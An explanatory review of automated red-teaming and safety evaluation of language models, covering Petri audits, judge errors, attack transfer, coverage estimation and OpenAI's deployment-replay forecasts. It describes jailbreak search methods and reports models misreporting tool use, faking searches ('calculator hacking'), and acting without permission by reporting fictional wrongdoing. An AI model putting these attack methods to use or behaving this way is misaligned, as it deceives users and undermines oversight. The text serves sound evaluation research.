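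The first release tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Several models tried to report wrongdoing at their fictional companies, sometimes even when the instructions made the "wrongdoing" plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. This finding is useful, but it also shows how much a result can depend on the plot. The models reported far less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

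Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that Petri's scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If the number of seeds about deception doubled, the average deception score could rise without any change in the model. The scores therefore don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They are more informative for comparing models tested on the same seeds.

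Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage research. Anthropic has since handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. The third version, released in 2026, has an add-on that runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in real use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seeds.

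### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

A program that repeatedly selects for high scores also selects for errors in the scoring. Samvelyan and colleagues saw this when they tested a version of their archive that kept whichever prompt had the higher Llama Guard score. This version produced more successes than the standard one by Llama Guard's measure, but fewer by GPT-4's, which was not used in the search. The standard version avoids some of this problem because its judge compares two responses instead of scoring each on a fixed scale, where the program can reach the maximum and stop improving.

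The problem is worse for specialised subjects. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic judge counted all the prompts in the archives as successes against four models, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94%. The gap was smaller on 100 general safety prompts, where human raters counted 70% as successes, GPT-4 counted 66% and Llama Guard counted 77%.

Judge errors also matter more as the target improves. Suppose that 2% of a program's attempts succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failures. About 35% of the flagged attempts are then false alarms. If the developer fixes most of the weaknesses and only 0.2% of attempts succeed, the share of false alarms rises to 85%. An attacker trained on those results would mostly learn to produce failed attempts that the judge flags as successes.

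Using the same model in several roles is also risky, because a model that fails to detect harm in a response it writes may fail to detect it when grading. Freenor and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker, the target and the judge. SiliconANGLE (2025) raised a similar concern about Petri, whose judges often share an underlying model with the targets. Petri 2.0 reduced the problem by using judges from three companies.

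### Attacks that work on only one model

The search rewards a prompt for beating the model in the loop, whether or not the weakness is common to other models. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by trying each archive on the other models, with four responses per prompt. On average, the success rate fell by half, but the results varied enormously:

| Model used in the search | Success on that model | Success on Llama 2 | Success on Mistral 7B |
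|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 95% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 1% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 3% | 93% |

Testing Llama 2 only with the Mistral prompts would have made it seem almost unbreakable, but 95% of the final prompts from a search run directly against Llama 2 broke it. This is probably because Mistral had weaker safeguards, so the program could succeed without finding prompts that would beat stronger ones. Attacks that beat Vicuna also rarely worked on Llama 2's safety-trained chat model, even though Vicuna's developers built it from a version of Llama 2.

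A successful transfer attack suggests that several models share a weakness, but a failed one is weak evidence that a system is safe. Searching for new attacks on that system directly is a much better test.

### Blind spots in the starting material

The choices of the people who set up a program can also limit the attacks it generates. *Rainbow Teaming* can fill only the cells that people put in its grid, and *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that broad lists of risks tend to leave out rare cases.

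In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) at Google addressed this by having developers list, with a language model's help, the harms, writing formats and regions that mattered for a product. The model then wrote prompts that combined them. Keyword searches found about 41 mentions of the listed regions per 100 prompts, compared with none in prompts from an adapted version of Perez and colleagues' method. The comparison favours *AART* because the team chose keywords to suit its own lists, but it still shows that a generator may never mention a region unless asked to.

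Lists don't guarantee balance, either. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia made up 53% of all mentions of regions. A developer of a global product would be unlikely to choose to give Micronesia that much attention, but the team had left the model's lists unedited for the demonstration.

Petri has a subtler version of this problem. Its seeds come from brainstorming, real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Anthropic advises seed writers to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and to drop drafts that are unlikely to produce a useful signal. This is practical, but it could easily exclude situations in which only a future model would misbehave.

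### Text that no person would write

Gradient search can produce strings that look like random fragments, because its objective does not measure grammar or meaning. Perez and colleagues avoided it because they wanted to find failures that users might encounter. Such strings also tend to stop working after small changes, and a developer can block some of them with a filter that detects improbable text.

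Methods based on language models produce more natural prompts, but the situations may still be odd. For example, an auditor might put all the incriminating evidence in a single email. Petri 2.0 added a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and returns any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also moved the opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some targets then failed to notice the opportunities. A lower score for acting without permission can therefore mean that the model never noticed the opportunity, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

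### Two attempts to widen the search

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to broaden an improved version of *Rainbow Teaming* by having the program rewrite prompts in a particular person's voice. They wrote four personas themselves, two "experts" in red teaming and two ordinary users. In other runs, a model invented a new persona and kept it if it seemed to suit the prompt better than the last one. Each run produced 2,000 prompts, which they scored for diversity, with a higher score meaning that the prompts shared fewer words.

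| Persona added | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Generated users | 15% | 0.67 |

Attacks written with the fixed experts succeeded more often, but the prompts were more alike. The historical revisionist did best largely because it moved requests into the past, a style already on the original program's list. Generated experts seem the best compromise, since they doubled the success rate without reducing diversity. The gains from the two fixed users are small enough to be due to chance, especially since the results of the ten variations the program wrote in each round probably weren't independent.

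The study provides little evidence that personas reproduce what different people would try. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and say they didn't design the method to imitate real testers. A prompt in the voice of a stay-at-home mother reflects how a language model portrays one, so the record of the prompt's source should name the model.

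*AutoRed* starts without any harmful requests. It gives an attacker model a description of a person, such as a pharmacist or an engineer, and asks for a harmful instruction from that person's point of view. The researchers ran an initial batch on six small models and used the results to train a verifier, a program that predicts how many of the six a prompt would succeed against. They kept prompts with a predicted score of 6 as a "hard" set of 820 and those with a score of 5 as a "medium" set of 6,342. The attacker model then revised prompts with low scores, but this was inefficient. In one test, a round of revision raised only 618 of 50,000 failed prompts to a score of 5 or 6.

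The hard set succeeded 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which was among the six models. Its prompts were also more varied than those of the other methods, with an average difference of 0.83 between pairs, compared with 0.67 for the next best and 0.47 for GCG. But the other methods started from fixed lists of requests, while *AutoRed* could choose its own topics. Song and colleagues showed that embeddings respond mainly to topic, so the larger difference may reflect more varied subjects rather than more varied ways of getting past a safeguard.

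The high success rates are also hard to interpret. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B whether the prompts might lead to unsafe responses, it flagged only 16% of the hard set, compared with over 99% of the requests in the benchmark by Souly and colleagues. The researchers conclude that *AutoRed* hides its intent well. But many of the prompts may be fairly harmless professional questions, and the judge may have been too strict about the answers. The paper names only one judge, Llama Guard 2, so the same program probably helped select the prompts and then scored them. A second judge, or specialists reading a sample of the answers, would help settle this.

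Attack prompts generated without seed requests still reflect their starting material. Among the personas behind the most successful prompts, 21% worked in healthcare or wellness and 19% in construction, while only 2% had a negative attitude. Language models had built the collection of personas from web pages, so people and jobs that rarely appear online are probably rare in the prompts too.

### Whether machine-made attacks are realistic

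Critics of automated attacks argue that developers learn little from them about real danger, because few users would write such prompts and a search may need tens of thousands of queries, which a company could notice and stop. Samvelyan and colleagues defend publishing their method by arguing that it is unlikely to attract criminals, since it needs a great deal of computing power (their runs took about two days on a large cluster) and isn't good at producing an attack for one specific purpose.

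Attackers can run programs too, as the espionage group that kept rebuilding its malware did. This objection has become stronger since 2024, because the long search no longer has to involve the system under attack. Song and colleagues trained their attack program only against a small Llama model that anyone can download. It then succeeded on 71% of benchmark requests against Claude Opus 4.6, with ten attempts at each. A company watching for a long search would have seen only those final attempts. Attack programs that run on a user's own hardware can also be fast. Two earlier ones that Song and colleagues measured took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds to write an attack, compared with 2.6 to 3.6 seconds for methods that repeatedly call a commercial model.

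Attacks that a program can generate easily don't necessarily elicit useful answers, and one that succeeds on a benchmark may not help someone commit a crime. These attacks are also evidence only about attackers with the same kind of access as the program. A gradient attack on a model with public weights is realistic, since anyone can download the model and run the same search. The same attack on a closed model assumes an insider, someone who has stolen the weights, or a string that transfers well from another model.

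So the objection is right about how common such prompts are, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore the failure. If a program that costs little to run can break a system under realistic limits on access and queries, a determined attacker probably can too, even if no person would have thought of the prompt.

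## How much ground each source covers

Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of failure or attack that a set of prompts can reveal, so it can only be measured against a stated list or space of them. For example, a school might list ten kinds of weakness that its tutoring program could have, including role play, ciphers, questions in Welsh and long conversations. If a tester's prompts could reveal four of them, their coverage is 40%.

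A large set of prompts can have low coverage. A set of 500 role-play prompts tests only role play, even if the prompts share hardly any words and 90% of them succeed. A set of 20 prompts that all fail may still cover eight of the ten kinds of attack.

Coverage therefore matters most when testers find nothing. Suppose the tutor has one weakness, equally likely to be any of the ten kinds, and the tester never misses a weakness of the four kinds covered. The tester then has a 0.4 chance of finding it, however many prompts they send.

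### The list determines the percentage

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks from 932 papers into 507 types and arranges them in a grid of four attacker goals, such as stealing information, by six techniques. It then checks three public benchmarks to see which of the 24 cells they test. HarmBench tests jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents that read hidden instructions.

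The three benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, they cover about 80%, because they test the areas researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, since research attention is a poor guide to danger. Counting cells equally isn't obviously right either, since five cells contain no attack types and one of those is among the six the benchmarks cover.

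The team also checked three other benchmarks, and none of the six includes attacks meant to slow a service down or run up its costs. A model could do well on all six and still be easy to attack in this way.

Another option is to weight each kind by the share of failures it causes. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) favours this in a discussion of language models' reliability. The method suits a developer who wants to fix common errors, but it gives almost no weight to a rare failure that could kill people.

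Even counting kinds of attack is hard, because one attack can have many names. Iyer and colleagues found the gradient attack GCG under 29 names in 376 papers. Someone who counted names could conclude that a test covered 29 kinds of attack when it covered only one.

### Measures that shallow variation can satisfy

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of categories in which at least one prompt succeeds. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six threat categories, so one lucky prompt in each would give a perfect score. The score would also drop if a developer fixed every weakness in one category, even though the test would cover as much as before.

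Category counts can be circular too. *AutoPI* (2026) generates prompt injections from a taxonomy and then measures their coverage with the same taxonomy. The paper acknowledges this and adds a check that doesn't use the taxonomy. When measured with one of the embedding models in that check, attacks from a rival method called PIMiner were more varied than AutoPI's.

Diversity scores based on wording are even easier to raise. The main diversity score in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) is higher when prompts share fewer individual words, so replacing words with synonyms would raise it.

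*Active Attacks* (2025) found that prompts could have embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning, that were fairly far apart and still fall mostly into one category of harm. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that embeddings mainly reflect topic, since one category, such as violent crime, contains many topics.

The *Active Attacks* team therefore sorted each prompt into one of 11 hazard categories or a twelfth for harmless prompts. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't. For a large set, the average distance is

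$$D = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$. This is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. It has an odd flaw, because the harmless category counts like any other. A set that is half violent crime and half harmless prompts scores 0.5, the same as an even split between violent crime and fraud.

A high success rate may indicate narrow coverage. *RedTopic* (2025) found that existing attack programs with higher success rates covered fewer topics, while the variety of their words and sentences had little relation to success. A developer who chooses the program with the highest success rate could therefore get one that covers relatively few topics.

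Clusters of similar failures or tactics seem closer to what testers want, but their number depends on the sample. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and infers that weaker models fail in more ways. That may be true, but a model that fails more often supplies more failures to cluster, and larger samples usually produce more clusters. *AutoPI* handles this better by comparing attackers on equal numbers of injections.

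The order of testing can also distort counts. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), most of the successes that relied on a foreign language were in French. The researchers had tried French first and counted only the first success against each model, so a success in another language counted only if French had failed against that model.

### People and programs against the same targets

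The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free website where users try to get protected language models to reveal secrets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

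This is an imperfect comparison of people and programs. Of the 347 cases the team counted as automated, 187 also included manual sessions. Users also chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program were probably more skilled and determined, which would raise the automated success rate. But people tended to automate when a challenge was hard, which would lower it.

The number of attempts is probably the biggest confounder in comparing automated and manual sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so automated sessions had far more chances to succeed. Mulla and colleagues also used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated, so people who gave up quickly were nearly always counted as manual.

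The gap almost disappears if coverage is measured by how many of the 30 challenges each group solved. According to the paper's results for each challenge, manual users as a group solved 28 and automated users 29, and together they solved all 30. Only about four people worked by hand on one of the two challenges that manual users never solved, and only about two used automation on the one that automated users never solved.

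(The paper also reports that manual solutions were faster, but its figures conflict. It gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a challenge that, according to its own table, nobody solved by hand.)

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, compared sources of attack ideas inside one automated system. Their program chooses from a library of attacks, and they tested it on Llama 3.1 70B with different libraries:

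| Attacks in the library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-devised only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but 82% matches its main results. If the team used the same 240 requests as in its main test, the three-point difference between human-devised and machine-proposed attacks could easily be due to chance.

The labels are also misleading. One of the four entries in the "human" library was PAIR, an automated method. The machine found many of its proposals in research papers, so some of those ideas came from people too. The experiment is better evidence that a program can build on published ideas than that it can replace the people who come up with them.

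The figures do suggest that the two libraries covered much the same ground. If the full library succeeded on every request that either half could break, then

$$75\% + 78\% - 82\% = 71\%$$

of requests fell to both, 4% only to the human-devised attacks and 7% only to the machine-proposed ones. The full system may have missed some requests that one half would have broken, in which case the overlap was smaller.

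Zhou and colleagues also claim that their program's prompts are about as diverse as those in a human-curated benchmark covering the same 314 risk categories. But they gave the program the names of all 314 categories, so its coverage came from the people who wrote the list. A map of embeddings supports their claim about variety within categories, though it shows only successful prompts from three broad categories.

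In 2024, Scale AI had experienced testers attack defended models in conversations of several turns. The testers did better than automated attacks that mostly sent a single message, but because they also had more turns, it's unclear how much of their advantage came from human skill. Newer programs can also hold long conversations.

*The Attacker Moves Second* offers a closer comparison, because people and a search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. Each scenario paired a model with a published defence against prompt injection. People broke all 29, and the program broke 69%. People as a group also needed fewer queries for their first success.

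But the contest had more than 500 participants, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. With that many people, somebody may well succeed even if each has only a small chance. The researchers acknowledge that pooling people and counting queries make the comparison difficult. Their result shows that a crowd can find failures that this program misses, but not that a typical tester would do better than the program. It also doesn't show how many different weaknesses either side found, since one success per scenario was enough.

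### Why the winner changes

Programs have an advantage when success depends on trying many small variations and the result is easy to check. In one Crucible challenge, a user had to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table. An automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, with a slightly misspelled table name. Few people would have continued that long. In another challenge, someone working by hand succeeded in only 12 attempts by thinking to present the request as a game.

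Even on the same task, whether a person or a program looks better can depend on how many attempts the program gets. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of success per attempt and stops after 20, while a program has a 0.5% chance per attempt. The person succeeds 64% of the time. The program succeeds 22% of the time with 50 attempts and 92% with 500.

More attempts help only with attacks that the method can produce. A program that sends single messages will never find a weakness that appears only after ten turns of friendly conversation, and a person who speaks only English won't find one that appears only in Zulu. Allowing more turns, by contrast, makes new kinds of attack possible.

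Testers can show the effect of budget with a discovery curve. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of agents that help with illegal tasks, estimates the share of harmful scenarios in which testers have found a jailbreak after each additional strategy they try. Curves for people and programs on the same scenarios would show where one overtakes the other. But these curves would count broken scenarios, so measuring coverage would require a separate curve for the number of distinct kinds of weakness found.

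### Estimating what nobody has found

Most lists contain only known kinds of failure. Biologists have a similar problem when estimating how many frogs live in a pond, so they catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many have marks. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) recommends the same method for security flaws.

Suppose that people find 40 kinds of failure in a system and a program finds 60, with 20 in common. The program found half of the people's 40. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the kinds, the program found about half of the total, which must be about 120:

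$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 60}{20} = 120$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of kinds that the people and the program each found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together they found $40 + 60 - 20 = 80$ kinds, which leaves about 40 of the estimated 120 unfound. The estimated coverage is 33% for the people, 50% for the program and 67% for the two combined.

Geer recommends a small correction that reduces bias, which lowers the total to 118. The usual 95% interval runs from about 90 to 146, so between 10 and 66 kinds could remain unfound. This range also assumes that the system doesn't change between the two searches, that every kind is equally easy to find, and that one side's discoveries don't affect the other's.

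Red teams often violate the last assumption because people and programs start from the same material. Suppose there really are 120 kinds, and both sides begin with a public collection of jailbreaks that reveals 20 of them, then search independently for the other 100. The people find 20 more and the program finds 40 more, with an expected overlap of 8. The totals are still 40 and 60, but the expected overlap is now 28.

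| | Independent searches | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Found by people | 40 | 40 |
| Found by the program | 60 | 60 |
| Found by both | 20 | 28 |
| Estimated total | 120 | 86 |
| True total | 120 | 120 |
| Estimated to be unfound | 40 | 14 |
| Actually unfound | 40 | 48 |

The shared seeds make the search look nearly complete when 40% of the kinds are still unfound. If the testers know which kinds came from the seeds, they can exclude those, estimate the number of remaining kinds as $20 \times 40 / 8 = 100$, and then add back the 20 seeded kinds to get the correct total of 120. This requires a record of where each prompt came from. It also doesn't correct for less obvious influences, such as a language model trained on the same forums the human testers read.

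Differences in how hard failures are to find cause the same error, because both sides tend to find the easy ones. Geer cites software researchers who advise grouping flaws by how easy they are to find and making a separate estimate for each group.

Other mistakes make the total too high. If the testers fail to match 5 of the 20 shared failures, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 160. Ecologists have the same problem when a genetic error makes one animal look like two, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The estimate also rises if people and programs specialise in different attacks, because their findings will overlap less than those of independent searchers. The overlap gives no information about kinds of failure that neither side could find.

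Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how misleading estimates can be when sources are not independent. The study uses overlaps between logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from all of them, so the logs correspond to testers. In the main live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 others for technical faults. This worked because one record showed the system's final state rather than its activity. With only the two activity logs, which the test had interrupted at the same time, the interval contained the true number in 10 of those 277 runs.

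A bad estimate may not look uncertain. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final record couldn't show. The estimate's interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true value only 18.7% of the time. A third searcher can help detect dependence between pairs of searchers, but the estimate always relies on some untestable assumption about what all three miss.

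Testers with only one source can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next failure they find will be of a new kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts this method to measure how well data cover the conditions a machine-learning system will meet in use. The basic method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If 200 successful attacks include 16 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 8%. This estimate applies only to further attacks from the same source. If an attack program succeeded 200 times with the same trick, the estimate would be zero, even if the system had dozens of other weaknesses.

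Little published work applies any of these estimates to red teaming of language models. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint that uses overlaps to judge the completeness of security audits by language models, but those audits test web applications, not the models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses related methods to estimate how many theorems language models know, which measures their knowledge rather than their failures.

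Geer suggested in 2015 having three or more independent teams attack the same target. For a language model, the teams would need to start from different material, keep their findings secret from one another and agree beforehand on when two failures count as the same kind. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Even with a finished grid of 24 cells, two people classifying a sample of attacks for Iyer and colleagues chose the same cell only 86% of the time.

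## Replaying ordinary conversations to estimate how often failures occur

Estimating how often users will meet each kind of failure takes a random sample of use, not just a count of the kinds, and a model that hasn't been released has no users to sample from. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this case called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and compares its forecasts for three models with the models' behavior after release.

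### How the replay works

Suppose a school wants to put a newer model in its tutoring program. It could take last month's sessions, cut each one off after a pupil's message and see what the new model says next. OpenAI does much the same:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old reply.
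2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the judge's instructions for every kind.
5. Count the failures. Their rate in the replay is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

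Freezing the judge prevents the developer from adjusting the definition of a failure until the forecast looks right.

The replay covers only one reply per conversation, so if the new model refuses a request, the replay doesn't show whether the user would have reworded it and succeeded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were about ordinary traffic, so the result provides little evidence about persistent attackers.

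The study used about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026. It included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results. Replayed conversations also seemed realistic to the model, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

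### Prompts chosen because they caused failures

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have long included results on a set called Challenging Prompts. Like replayed ordinary conversations, these come from real users, so a label such as "production data" would fit both. But Challenging Prompts are conversations chosen because earlier models gave bad answers in them, and OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

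GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, it produced disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed violence in 14, so the failure rates on the curated set did not show which problem was more common.

To turn these scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

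$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

Here $x$ is a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts and $q$ is its rate in real use. Three points are very few for estimating two unknowns. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. The prompts about extremism were no use because none of the earlier models had failed on any of them.

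### How good the forecasts were

When deciding whether to release a model, a developer first wants to know which failures will become more common. Replay and the Challenging Prompts were each used to predict this for nine content categories across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from replay had the correct direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts.

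This advantage came entirely from two categories. The replay was right and the prompts wrong in three cases on extremism, where the prompts showed no change, and in two cases on help with violent crime. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right in 8 and the prompts in 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

The forecasts of actual rates were decent on the whole. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, which would mean predicting 15 failures per 100,000 when the true number is 10. Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse:

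| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

For GPT-5.4, the replay's estimates were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The average advantage was just significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release weren't significantly better than those estimates (p = 0.13). They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

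A simpler rival did better than the Challenging Prompts. It assumes that every failure will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model. The replay beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score for a forecast $p$, when the judge finds $K$ failures in $N$ replies, is

$$-\frac{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. Common failures have the most influence on the average. The replay gained a lot by foreseeing that lying about tools would triple, then lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

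Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but the comparison favors the replay, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 categories. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The study supports a more limited use of the replay, as an alarm for large changes that a developer would then investigate.

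Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, is the method's worst error and also its best discovery. The replay predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found it when they later audited a replay for that model, so OpenAI would have known about it before release if the audit had been run then.

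The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concludes that no such behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

### Where the errors came from

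A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The team separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write $r(A \mid B)$ for the failure rate when model $A$ replays conversations from model $B$, and $R(A)$ for the real rate of model $A$. Then

$$\frac{r(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}{R(\text{new})} = \frac{r(\text{new} \mid \text{new})}{R(\text{new})} \times \frac{r(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}{r(\text{new} \mid \text{new})}$$

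The first ratio on the right compares the same model on the same traffic, inside and outside the replay, so apart from sampling noise it measures the error the replay environment introduces. The second ratio compares results for the same model in the same environment, with only the conversations changed.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves real users. This explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on how the browser tool behaves.

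This is mostly good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the study covers closely related models released within about seven months, so it provides little evidence about a release that changes what people use the model for, such as a new ability to run a business's accounts. For a single model, failure rates often changed more from week to week than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

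For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and reported the change in failure rates. If the replay environment inflates both rates by the same factor, that factor cancels. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and little change overall. The median error due to the environment had fallen to a factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI had changed its procedure so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Frequent improvements to the method can therefore prevent the checks after release that give reason to trust the forecasts.

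Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the result of each action. At first, another model that judged whether sessions were real or simulated mistook simulated ones for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

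The simulator and the model checking it were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a different checker might notice something this one missed. OpenAI already uses such replays in its safety reports. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations as a substitute

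Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT's private logs, so the team tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. They had three models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

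That is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

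Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the judge increased the average error for these behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because an answer alone seldom shows how unsure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses one model to generate whole scenarios for testing another. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs.

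This agreement is surprising because WildChat is mostly short, everyday chat, while Petri's prompts are elaborate fictions about deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. WildChat prompts may measure a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

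Newer models tended to score better on both tests, which alone could produce similar rankings even if the tests measured different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help to rule this out. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models on the Petri chart from their release dates. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but OpenAI made both judges.

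### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

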